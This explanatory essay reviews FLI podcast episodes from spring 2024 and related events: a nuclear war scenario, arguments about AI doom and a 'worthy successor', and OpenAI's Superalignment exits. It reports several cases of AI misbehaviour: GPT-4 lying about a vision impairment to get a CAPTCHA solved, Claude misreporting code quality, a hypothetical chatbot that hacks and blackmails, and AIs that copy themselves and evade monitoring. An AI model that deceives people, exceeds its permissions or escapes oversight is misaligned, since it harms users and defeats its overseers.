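# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, April to June 2024, and the Seoul Summit and OpenAI Departures of That Quarter

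## The podcast and its six episodes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including human extinction. It lists artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as its main concerns, and describes its work as grantmaking, public education and advocacy at the United Nations, in Washington and in Brussels. It drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of AI governance principles, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with FLI's executive director Anthony Aguirre, called FLI one of the oldest and most prominent organisations working on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future.

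The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works on much more than AI. Its April 2024 newsletter, *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, leads with a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, followed by a campaign to ban deepfakes. Further down, it covers a briefing that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, gave to a US House of Representatives task force, and a Brussels screening of FLI's simulation of a nuclear exchange. A short notice of two new podcast episodes appears near the end.

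Gus Docker hosts and directs the podcast. He studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About* page. He usually talks to one guest for an hour or more, and FLI publishes the recording with a short description and timed chapters. Episode lengths vary a good deal. In the summer of 2024, the interview with former Irish president Mary Robinson ran half an hour, and the one with policy analyst Samuel Hammond ran two and a quarter hours.

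Four terms recur in the discussions of AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Much of FLI's concern is that companies will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align one. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

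FLI released six podcast episodes between early April and late June 2024. During the same period, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, and governments met at the AI Seoul Summit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, also published *Situational Awareness*, a long forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence.

| Date (2024) | Guest | Length | Subject | Outside events before the next episode |
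|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Annie Jacobsen | 1 h 26 min | How a nuclear war could unfold | |
| 19 April | Liron Shapira | 1 h 26 min | The goals of a superintelligence | |
| 3 May | Dan Faggella | 1 h 45 min | The race to AGI, and whether to build it | 14–15 May: OpenAI resignations; 21–22 May: AI Seoul Summit |
| 24 May | Christian Nunes, with Max Tegmark | 37 min | Deepfakes and the law | 4 June: *Situational Awareness* |
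| 7 June | Christian Ruhl | 1 h 36 min | Preventing war between the US and China | |
| 21 June | Anton Korinek | 1 h 32 min | Automation, wages and the economics of AI | |

None of the six episodes names any of the three events in its title, description or chapter headings. This is unsurprising for the first three, which came out before the resignations. For the other three, it is weak evidence about what people said. The chapter "Hotlines between countries" in the Ruhl episode, for example, covers 22 minutes of conversation, which could include a remark about Seoul or OpenAI. An episode that FLI published two days after the summit may well have been recorded before it, but the show notes give only publication dates.

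The recordings are public, so anyone can check what was said by listening. Reading it is harder, because some episode pages, such as the Future of Life Institute's page for *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War*, have video and audio players, a description and chapter times, but no transcript. The chapter lists show an episode's topics and how long each one took. A guest's own writing and other interviews are a better record of the details of their argument.

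### Annie Jacobsen's nuclear war scenario

The podcast ranges beyond AI, which none of the opening episode's eleven chapter headings mentions. The guest, Annie Jacobsen, is an American journalist and Pulitzer Prize finalist who writes about military and intelligence programmes. Her book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, which had just come out, tells a fictional story minute by minute, based on declassified documents and interviews with former defence secretaries, commanders and weapons scientists. The episode's chapters start with the scenario and then cover who would attack, how anyone would detect it, time pressure, submarines and interceptor missiles. Jacobsen discussed the same topics in print and in other interviews.

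Jacobsen's war scenario begins with North Korea, and she gave two reasons in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of 'Nuclear War'* (Mechanic, 2024). The physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first thermonuclear device, said that his greatest fear had always been a leader who launches for reasons nobody will ever know. North Korea also gives no notice of its missile tests, and by her count it had launched 100 missiles since January 2022, so American officers have to work out each time whether they are watching a test.

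In the book, a mobile launcher fires a single intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with a one-megaton warhead at Washington. American satellites detect the launch within seconds. *When the World Ends in 72 Minutes* (Collina, 2024) gives the timings that follow. The president hears of the attack after 3 minutes and 15 seconds. At 9 minutes, the United States tries to shoot the missile down and fails. Meanwhile, a North Korean submarine has fired a second missile at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. At 23 minutes, after that warhead has exploded, the president orders a strike on North Korea with 82 warheads. At 33 minutes, the Pentagon is destroyed.

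The war spreads beyond the United States and North Korea because of geography. Ard (2024), in *Nuclear War*, a review for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, explains that the American retaliation includes 50 Minuteman III missiles from Wyoming, whose range forces them to cross Russia on the way to North Korea. Russia's early-warning satellites have a poor reputation. Forty-one minutes after the first launch, Russia detects what looks like a massive American attack and answers with 1,000 warheads. North Korea sets off an electromagnetic pulse weapon, which disables electronics, over the United States. The United States then fires everything it has left at Russia. The exchange is over by 72 minutes, and Jacobsen cites an estimate that the resulting nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out sunlight, would kill 5 billion people.

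The time pressure comes from two American policies. Under *sole authority*, the president alone decides whether to launch. Under *launch on warning*, the president can fire back once sensors have detected an attack, before anything has landed. Jacobsen told Mechanic, "We do not wait to absorb a nuclear blow." Together, these policies leave the president about six minutes to choose from a list of strike options. Former defence secretaries told Jacobsen that most presidents know little about the procedure because everyone assumes they will never need it.

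Peter Huessy, writing for the defence news site Warrior Maven, objects that she takes American strategy to rest on an *automatic* launch on warning. As Collina describes it, the policy allows such a launch but does not require one. Collina also points out that the president in the book doesn't strictly launch on warning, since he gives the order after the explosion in California. He is still rushed, though, because another warhead is on its way to Washington, and Collina thinks the haste causes the harm. If the Secret Service had first moved the president somewhere safe, the decision could have waited for better information.

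The pressure to launch early comes mostly from missiles in silos. ICBMs sit in fixed places that an enemy can target, so commanders feel that they must use them or lose them. Jacobsen says nobody can reliably find submarines at sea, which removes the pressure to launch their missiles early. It also makes submarines frightening in her story, where the one off California succeeds in firing. She says they can fire within about 15 minutes of an order, compared with as little as one minute for other weapons on alert. Collina adds that American submarines could have hit North Korea without sending anything over Russia, and concludes that the United States would have fared far better in this scenario with no ICBMs.

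### Interceptors

Jacobsen calls the belief that the United States could shoot down incoming nuclear missiles "pure fantasy". The country has 44 interceptors, while Russia alone has 1,674 warheads ready to launch. The interceptors are too heavily outnumbered to stop a Russian attack, and few people dispute this.

A single North Korean missile is the kind of attack the system exists to stop. The interceptors hit their target in roughly half of tests, and Ard gives 55 per cent under ideal conditions. In the book, the United States fires four interceptors and all of them miss. On the test figures alone, and assuming each shot is independent, that would happen about one time in sixteen at a 50 per cent hit rate and one time in twenty-five at 55 per cent.

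Jacobsen argues that the test figures overstate how well the system works. In *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities* (Cowen, 2025), she told the economist Tyler Cowen that the tests are "curated", in that the crews know a target is coming. The warhead travels at about 14,000 miles an hour, 500 miles or more above the earth, so stopping it is very different from stopping the short-range rockets that Israel's Iron Dome intercepts. Ard's summary of the book gives another reason for doubt. The satellites can follow the missile for the five minutes or so in which its engines burn, then lose it as it coasts through space. The sea-based radar meant to find it again gives many false alarms, and decoys could make things worse. Faults like these would spoil all four shots at once, so the four chances are not independent, and the multiplication above overstates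 the chance of an interception by an unknown amount. Cowen suggested a 20 per cent chance of stopping a lone missile and asked for Jacobsen's number. She declined to give one, saying that it was "all or nothing".

### Cyberattacks and the power of one person

The FLI episode ends with two chapters, "Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks" (about six minutes) and "Concentration of power" (about eight minutes). FLI has put nothing in writing about either discussion beyond these headings. Cyberattack does not seem to be a large theme of the book. A review published by CISS, a strategic studies institute in Pakistan, lists the relatively small role of cyber warfare and AI among the book's drawbacks.

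Jacobsen has been much more explicit about concentrated power elsewhere. When Cowen asked who should advise a president during the six minutes, she declined to answer and insisted that no human should have such power. She also worries about sole authority in North Korea, where it is hard to imagine an adviser telling the leader something unwelcome. Collina's partial remedy for the American side is to let a president order a first strike only jointly with Congress or some of its members. That would guard against a reckless president, but it would not have changed Jacobsen's story, in which North Korea strikes first.

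### How far the scenario holds up

Jacobsen argues that deterrence, the threat of retaliation that is supposed to prevent any first strike, could fail, and that once it fails, nobody can stop the war. She combines these two claims, but they should be treated separately.

Ard, a retired CIA officer, disputes the claim about deterrence. He writes that a surprise attack like this one would require an extraordinary intelligence failure, and that North Korea's leaders still seem more committed to survival than to national suicide. A fictional attack cannot show that deterrence is bankrupt. That seems right, and Jacobsen partly concedes it, since she told Cowen that she was describing what could happen and that hers was not the only scenario. The book gives no probability for the first launch and no basis for estimating one.

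The claim that the war cannot stop is the bolder of the two, and the criticism of it is stronger. Ragland, in a review titled *Nuclear War* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, says that the book follows a worst-case path with little room for de-escalation. It largely leaves out legal safeguards, coordination between agencies and the role of allies such as Japan and South Korea, and it may obscure the tools that states have built for such a crisis, including back channels. Jacobsen's main evidence that the war could not be stopped is Proud Prophet, a two-week war game that President Reagan ordered in 1983. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who took part, recalled that however the war began, it ended in the same terrible way. This supports her claim, but the evidence is limited. By Jacobsen's own account, censors have blacked out about 95 per cent of the declassified pages she has seen, and a single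 exercise from 1983 can't establish that escalation is certain today.

She is just as sure that the United States would fire back if Russia or China launched everything by mistake. She told Cowen that the people who would carry out the order had told her so. Cowen put the chance at 60 or 70 per cent, reasoning soundly that an official talking to a journalist has every incentive to say he would do his job, whether or not he would.

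The route over Russia matters most, because without it the war in the book might have stayed between two countries. Some critics say that American planners would never send ICBMs that way and would use submarines. Collina replies on Jacobsen's behalf that people make bad decisions all the time, especially in a crisis. This reply works as a defence of the plot, but it also means that the end of the world in the book depends on one avoidable mistake. To prevent that mistake, Collina would forbid any ICBM mission that crosses a nuclear-armed country other than the target.

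The book offers no policy. In interviews Jacobsen points to Reagan, who watched the television film *The Day After* in 1983, wrote that it left him depressed, and later negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,500. She presents this as cause and effect, which oversimplifies the history, since Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985. She concludes that talks and disarmament make everyone safer. Cowen was not persuaded. He argued that a country that disarms may lose the ability to strike back, which could tempt an enemy to attack first. He also argued that if nuclear weapons disappeared, mutual deterrence might shift to biological weapons, or to AI "as a kind of weapon", with which the world has much less practice.

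## April and early May: the goals of a superintelligence and whether to build one

The next two episodes were about AI. Liron Shapira, the guest on 19 April, thinks a superintelligence could easily wipe out humanity. Dan Faggella, the guest on 3 May, thinks humanity could rightly hand the future to one, provided it was the right kind.

Shapira is an entrepreneur who has protested outside OpenAI's headquarters with the campaign group PauseAI. He takes most of his case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom he first read as a student, and tries to put it in plainer language. The chapters in the Future of Life Institute's *Liron Shapira on Superintelligence Goals* (2024) cover, in order, what intelligence is, where dangerous goals come from, and what anyone could do about them. He made many of the same arguments at greater length in two other interviews, one four months before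 the episode and one the month after.

### Intelligence and human values

The episode opens with "Intelligence as optimization-power", meaning the ability to find actions that bring about a chosen outcome. Intelligence in this sense doesn't require consciousness or a personality. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee, Shapira describes the ideal case as an "outcome pump", an imaginary device that returns whichever action is most likely to produce the outcome you want. No real computer could do this perfectly, but he thinks there is room to do it far better than people do.

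Shapira argued that we can't infer an AI's character from the process that made it, so a chatbot trained to predict kind human text won't necessarily be kind. His example was evolution, a cutthroat process that produced people who donate their kidneys. Jaffee pointed out that this example is rather encouraging, since a cruel process produced kindness, and Shapira agreed that nice AIs were possible. His argument therefore removes one reason to be confident that chatbots will be kind, but it doesn't give a reason to expect bad values.

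He also denies that predicting text limits an AI to imitation. He borrows an example from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. To predict the murderer's name on the last page of a mystery novel, a model has to work out who did it. In *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me*, a May 2024 interview with the journalist Robert Wright, Shapira applies this to a well-known test of GPT-4. Testers had the model hire a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Shapira accepts that GPT-4 might have copied this sort of lie from its training text, but he worries about an AI that works out for itself that lying is the best way to get the job done.

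### Goal-completeness

The episode spends only three minutes on Shapira's own contribution, the idea of *goal-completeness*. He had explained it at more length in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. An AI is goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and produce actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. The idea is modelled on *Turing-completeness*, the property of a machine that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

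In the 1970s, a simple electronic product like the arcade game Breakout had its own circuit board, which could do nothing else. Today, an electric toothbrush contains a general-purpose chip and a small program that runs a timer. With a different program, the same chip could control a microwave oven. Shapira notes that the toothbrush now has the same basic design as the computer that guided the Apollo moon landings, and that someone who understood computation could have predicted this.

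He expects AI to develop in the same way, with companies ending up with a huge general engine for achieving goals and a statement of the goal that might be a few sentences long. He told Jaffee that this is why a very helpful system could be only a small change away from a disastrous one, since a hacker or a careless owner would only have to alter the statement.

Commenters on the post raised two good objections. Razied cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of pursuing goals beats random action when averaged over every possible goal. Shapira called this pedantic, since most possible computations are just as far beyond any real computer. That answer is fair in practice, because people care about only a tiny share of possible goals, but it weakens the analogy. Turing-completeness is an exact property that mathematicians can prove, while goal-completeness comes in degrees and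 depends on what counts as "effectively".

The other objection came from a computer engineer, who argued that general-purpose chips took over because they were cheap and reliable. Engineers still don't trust them completely. The designer of one water heater added a fuse that cuts the power if the chip leaves the heating element on. The engineer expected companies to cut a general AI down to a narrow one before letting it control anything important. Shapira replied that the general system would do the job better, so companies would use it anyway. The success of general-purpose chatbots supports his view that the technology is heading toward general systems, but it doesn't show how much authority companies will give them.

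A goal-complete AI could pursue a terrible goal or a harmless one. To get from there to danger, Shapira needs another argument.

### Different goals, same steps

This argument is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Shapira isn't a car enthusiast, but he drives because a car helps him do most of the things he wants. In the same way, money, computing power and influence over people would help an AI with almost any task, including building a water park for humans to enjoy.

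Shapira gave Wright a more concrete example, in which the owner of a skateboard shop asks a future chatbot to increase sales and it supplies a program to run. The program breaks into poorly defended computers to get free computing power, then blackmails a marketing expert into helping. Wright suggested telling the chatbot not to do anything illegal. Shapira answered that plenty of harmful things are legal, and that nobody knows how to list all the limits we would want.

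The usefulness of power is hard to deny, but the inference that an AI will therefore seize it is weaker. Shapira assumes that an AI will use any plan that works unless someone has given it a moral framework, and he thinks nobody knows how to do that reliably. If training gave an AI a strong aversion to blackmail, the usefulness of blackmail would have little effect on whether the AI used it.

Wright also asked why an AI that caused havoc while making a billion paperclips wouldn't stop once it had made them. Shapira compared AI to early life, in which organisms that spread outcompeted those that didn't. An AI with modest aims would likewise lose its resources to more aggressive ones, or would foresee this and make itself more aggressive. Wright replied that we can explain exactly how natural selection favours reproduction in living things. The argument about AI requires several self-modifying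 systems already competing for resources, but the skateboard shop example has only one.

### FOOM

Shapira uses *FOOM* for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it soon far surpasses humans. In the simplest version, a program writes a better program, shuts itself down and runs the new one. The successor could work completely differently inside but would probably keep the same goal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that hardware would slow this down, because companies would have to build so many data centres. Shapira points out that the human brain runs on about 12 watts. He thinks that if evolution could make something that efficient, better algorithms could produce a superintelligence on the computers we already have. The brain does show that efficient intelligence is possible, but evolution took a very long time to produce it, and an AI might not find the right algorithm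 quickly. Shapira told Jaffee that if progress really did need data centres a thousand or a million times larger, he would no longer expect doom within the next couple of decades. Economic models of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does the research that improves AI, also depend heavily on the hardware constraint.

### Defence and the single chance

The episode also covers whether AI can defend us against AI. A few months earlier, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed speeding up defensive technology, such as cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. Shapira liked Buterin's description of the problem but saw little merit in his solution. Shapira argued that an AI capable of defending you against a superintelligence would itself be a general problem-solver, and a small change could turn it into a threat. This is a reasonable objection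 to defending against a superintelligence with another AI, but it is weaker against better vaccines or more secure software, which would make an attack harder whoever was behind it.

Another chapter is called "An Apollo program for AI safety". Shapira had told Jaffee that the best available plan might be a trusted Manhattan Project, in which top scientists treated unaligned AI as a wartime enemy. He thought such a project would have a chance of solving alignment before AI became too capable. But he told Wright that alignment is probably a 50-year problem, and compared it to P versus NP, a computer science question that had been open since 1971. A crash programme suits a problem that can be solved mostly through effort. If alignment will take 50 years, the more important part of his plan is the pause in AI development that he campaigns for.

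Shapira considers the problem urgent because he thinks we may get only one try. Companies currently correct their models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate the answers. Shapira agrees that this worked well on GPT-4, because an expert could tell when it was wrong. But a person rating a superhuman plan might miss its flaws, like a bad teacher who doesn't notice that the cleverest pupil passes every test without learning the subject. Jaffee suggested that checking a plan might be easier than making one. That is true of mathematical proofs, but Shapira doubts that it is true of long, complicated code that will act in the real world, and he is probably right.

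Evidence from weaker systems therefore can't reassure him much. When an AI learns to do something new and nothing terrible happens, he lowers his estimate a little. He would lower it a lot only if an AI became better than people at general problem-solving and still didn't FOOM, which he considers almost a logical impossibility. His position is consistent, but the only way to test it decisively is to build such an AI, which he wants to prevent.

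### Do trained models have goals of their own?

The best objection to Shapira is that a trained model may not start with any goal that conflicts with ours. Someone named Ishan put this to Shapira in June 2026, at a public debate at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley. Ishan said that a model is blank before training and has no hidden wish to kill people that engineers must suppress. Ishan argued that when Anthropic's model Claude lies about the quality of its code, it does so because its developers accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour, not because it has a secret plan.

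Shapira didn't really dispute this account of Claude. He argued that self-copying superintelligent programs are an "attractor state", a condition the world will tend to fall into, as the early Earth did with life. Most AIs might be nice, but it would only take one that started to spread like a computer virus, and some viruses have done far more damage than their authors intended. This answer makes his case depend less on the goals of a typical model and more on what would happen if an unusual one escaped. But Ishan was right to ask for evidence that the world is heading for such a state, and an analogy with the origin of life doesn't provide much.

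Another debater, Slava, thought that future AI would consist of teams of agents whose messages to each other people could read, with weaker AIs helping to monitor them. Shapira agreed that such a system would be easier to inspect, but said that an AI trying to copy itself would have good reason to drop that transparency.

In another 2026 debate, Shapira faced Mike Israetel, a sports scientist and YouTuber, who argued that AI companies choose their models' initial goals and choose decent ones. Anthropic, for instance, has written a constitution for Claude. Shapira said he might trust Claude over the average person to make a moral decision. But he fears that an AI capable of running a company or an army will also have a ruthless, game-playing side, like the Go program AlphaGo, and that its moral reasoning won't restrain that side. Israetel asked why the two would be separate. Shapira admitted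 he hadn't yet made a convincing case and moved on to how hard it would be to recover from a mistake.

Good moral reasoning in conversation is evidence against the idea that training on human text produces an alien with no grasp of our values. It is weaker evidence about how a model will act when it has a long task, a target to hit and nobody watching. Shapira's case now rests mainly on the gap between how a model reasons in conversation and how it might act under those conditions.

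Shapira's forecasts have changed less than his arguments. In 2023 and 2024, he put the chance of doom at 50 per cent by 2040, and he told Wright that he was worried about GPT-5. When he republished that interview after GPT-5's release, he acknowledged that the model hadn't been a monster. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from mid-2026, he gives 50 per cent by 2050, ten years later than before. He still gives a 10 per cent chance of FOOM within a year or two. He describes these numbers as rough and has said that 50 per cent could stand for anything between 10 and 90.

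### The worthy successor

Shapira considers losing control to AI a disaster, while Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks whether we should want to keep control forever. The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) has chapters on whether we should eventually create AGI and on his main idea, the *worthy successor*, a posthuman intelligence so valuable that humanity could rightly hand the future to it.

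For a powerful AI to qualify, Faggella asks above all that it have two traits. The first is consciousness, since a mind that feels nothing has no experiences to value. The second is what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* sets similar conditions and shows how hard they could be to meet. In humans, consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. Another of its conditions is that the AIs be distinct individuals, but it isn't clear whether many copies of one model would form a society or a single hive mind. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make them, but it might have no use for music.

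Shapira's argument matters most for Faggella's here. Shapira told Jaffee that by default he expects a universe full of "paperclips or something" with no consciousness in it. If he is right, a company that rushes to build a superintelligence will probably get an unworthy successor. Faggella would have to solve something very like the alignment problem and would also need a test for consciousness, which nobody has.

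In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. On this view, we shouldn't let a worthy successor replace us just because it has a better mind. They would consider a successor only if something else, such as an incurable virus, had already brought us to the edge of extinction.

Faggella thinks creating such a successor should be the purpose of AI, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. He doesn't believe moral value will always reside mainly in humans. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, has defended a related view. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch a child off. He also said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

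Sutton is probably right about DNA, and few philosophers would say that only humans can matter. But that only supports making room for other minds, not killing or displacing the people who already exist. Parents usually expect their children to outlive them, not to kill them. Parents also choose to have a child, whereas a company that built humanity's successor would be choosing for everyone.

Faggella has kept working on the idea through his own podcast, *The Trajectory*, where he interviews researchers and policymakers about what should come after humanity. Some of them have reframed the question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, suggested that the successor should be a wiser civilisation, helped by AI. Faggella also held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors in September 2025. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, the former congressman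 Brad Carson told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him "a brave man" for coming.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) makes a more cautious proposal. It argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that can revise their values through reflection, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. This avoids the worst of the objection to Faggella, because an AI can make decisions without replacing us. But people would still need to be able to tell whether an AI meets those conditions.

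### Who should control development

Faggella maps these disagreements on a grid called the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. One axis is the future a person wants, from one that stays human to one that belongs to posthuman minds. The other is how the world should govern development, from tight control to open competition. The grid is useful because people often treat the two questions as one. Someone could want a strong world authority either to prevent a successor or to make sure we build a good one.

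On the second axis, Shapira accepts the danger of centralized power because he thinks the alternative is worse. "Risks from centralized power" is the longest chapter of his episode, at ten minutes, and he told Jaffee that putting advanced AI in the hands of one trusted project was "fraught with peril". He also told Wright that an AI perfectly aligned with one ambitious person could create hell on earth. The government project that Aschenbrenner described that June raises the same problem. Open source, where a company lets anyone download and modify its model, worries Shapira even more. In the same interview, he called Meta's push for it a bigger villain than OpenAI. This fits his view of goal-completeness, because if a few sentences separate a helpful system from a lethal one, publishing the system lets anyone write those sentences.

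Faggella's episode has nearly 16 minutes on how AI will change the balance of power between institutions and six on open source, but FLI's description doesn't give his position on either. The last 40 minutes cover what drives and limits AI progress and which industries use it, subjects close to his work. His framework suggests one difference from Shapira, who sees central control as a way to stop a superintelligence until someone can align it. If you want a worthy successor, you intend control to be temporary, and you also have to ask when the people in charge should give it up.

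Neither man has a good answer to who would run such a project. Israetel told Shapira that he was more worried about people controlling a superintelligence than about a superintelligence controlling itself, and he expected many competing labs to prevent any one system from taking over. Shapira thinks that competition would be deadly too, and claimed at LessOnline that even aligned superintelligences would lead to a lethal equilibrium. If he is right, someone would have to limit who could build these systems even after alignment was solved. That strengthens the case for central control, but it also increases the danger of choosing the wrong people to exercise it.

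## May: the Seoul summit, the OpenAI departures and an episode on deepfakes

Shapira and Faggella disagreed about what advanced AI should be for, and neither had a good answer to who should control it. In May 2024, AI companies controlled it, and little limited them except a few laws and their own voluntary promises. One of the best-known promises concerned a research team at OpenAI that was disbanded that month.

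### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and lead to human extinction. They also shared Shapira's worry that people couldn't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than themselves.

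Their plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast computing power. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. They would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and check that their tests detected the misalignment. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

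OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power, or *compute*, that it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The wording gave the company a lot of latitude. Because the promise was based on what OpenAI had on that date, the promised amount would fall to 10 per cent of the total if the company doubled its compute. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem as a whole, and expected other teams to contribute.

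*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to 20 per cent, according to six people familiar with its work. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew's summary, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1 or 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

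That figure fits the slowest of the three schedules, so OpenAI could argue that it hadn't yet broken its promise by May 2024. The argument is weak, because a company planning to deliver most of the compute later had no obvious reason to close the team after ten months.

### Why the leaders left

Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Leike gave his reasons for leaving on X on 17 May, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

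Sutskever made no such complaint, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He also had another reason to leave, having voted with other board members in November 2023 to fire chief executive Sam Altman, whom the company soon rehired after a staff revolt. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never returned to work after that and had no part in running the team. His resignation is therefore much weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety work than Leike's. His absence still hurt the team, because nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five sources said the compute shortage worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the start.

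OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining members, who numbered around 25. The company said it was integrating their work more deeply with the rest of its research, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams. A reasonable argument for this is that developers may find a separate department easier to ignore than a colleague working on the same model. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment's history doesn't support either side much, since it was a dedicated team and still didn't get the chips OpenAI had publicly promised.

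Holmes accepted in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", and said they were willing to delay releases. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work for future ones. Testing can catch many faults in a current model, but if the team's founders were right that human supervision stops working on much smarter systems, this approach postpones the hardest problem.

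On 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee, which would spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards, and said it had begun training its next frontier model. Altman sat on the committee, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. John Schulman, the head of alignment science, was also a member. He had left OpenAI by late August, and Fortune (2024) named him alongside seven other departing researchers.

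OpenAI fixed part of this in September. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would be independent of management and could delay a model's release. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Altman was no longer listed as a member. This was a real improvement, although the committee's members still belonged to OpenAI's own board.

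### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Former employees could have told outsiders how serious the problems were, but most had signed agreements not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper broke the story at Vox in the week of the resignations, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her main findings. The agreements banned criticism for life and prohibited signers from admitting that the agreements existed. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. In two cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to decide.

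Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. But Piper found his signature on a document that gave the company the power to take back shares, as the newsletter Transformer noted. In 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about his knowledge of OpenAI's practices, Fortune (2025) reported. The signature and the accusation both cast doubt on Altman's account, but neither proves that he knew about the provision.

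The company quickly backed down, telling former employees on 23 May that it wouldn't cancel their shares and releasing most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The ban remained only in agreements where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, called for broader whistleblower protection in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than outsiders do, and have only weak duties to share what they know. Until governments oversee these companies properly, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They considered existing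 whistleblower laws inadequate because these mostly protect people who report crimes.

That last point is the strongest in the letter, because an engineer who thinks a safety test is careless may have no illegal act to report. The signatories asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and support open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information after other channels have failed. A company could reasonably worry about this demand, although the signatories accepted that employees should first use a proper anonymous process where one exists.

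The letter describes no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was blunter and told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. He gave no details, perhaps partly because of the confidentiality agreements, so outsiders couldn't tell how much danger he had seen.

### What governments and companies agreed in Seoul

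The AI Seoul Summit took place on 21 and 22 May, days after the resignations, and OpenAI was among the companies that made new promises there. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted it as a smaller successor to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It produced four texts, which news reports often conflated.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Main content |
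|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Cooperation on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity |
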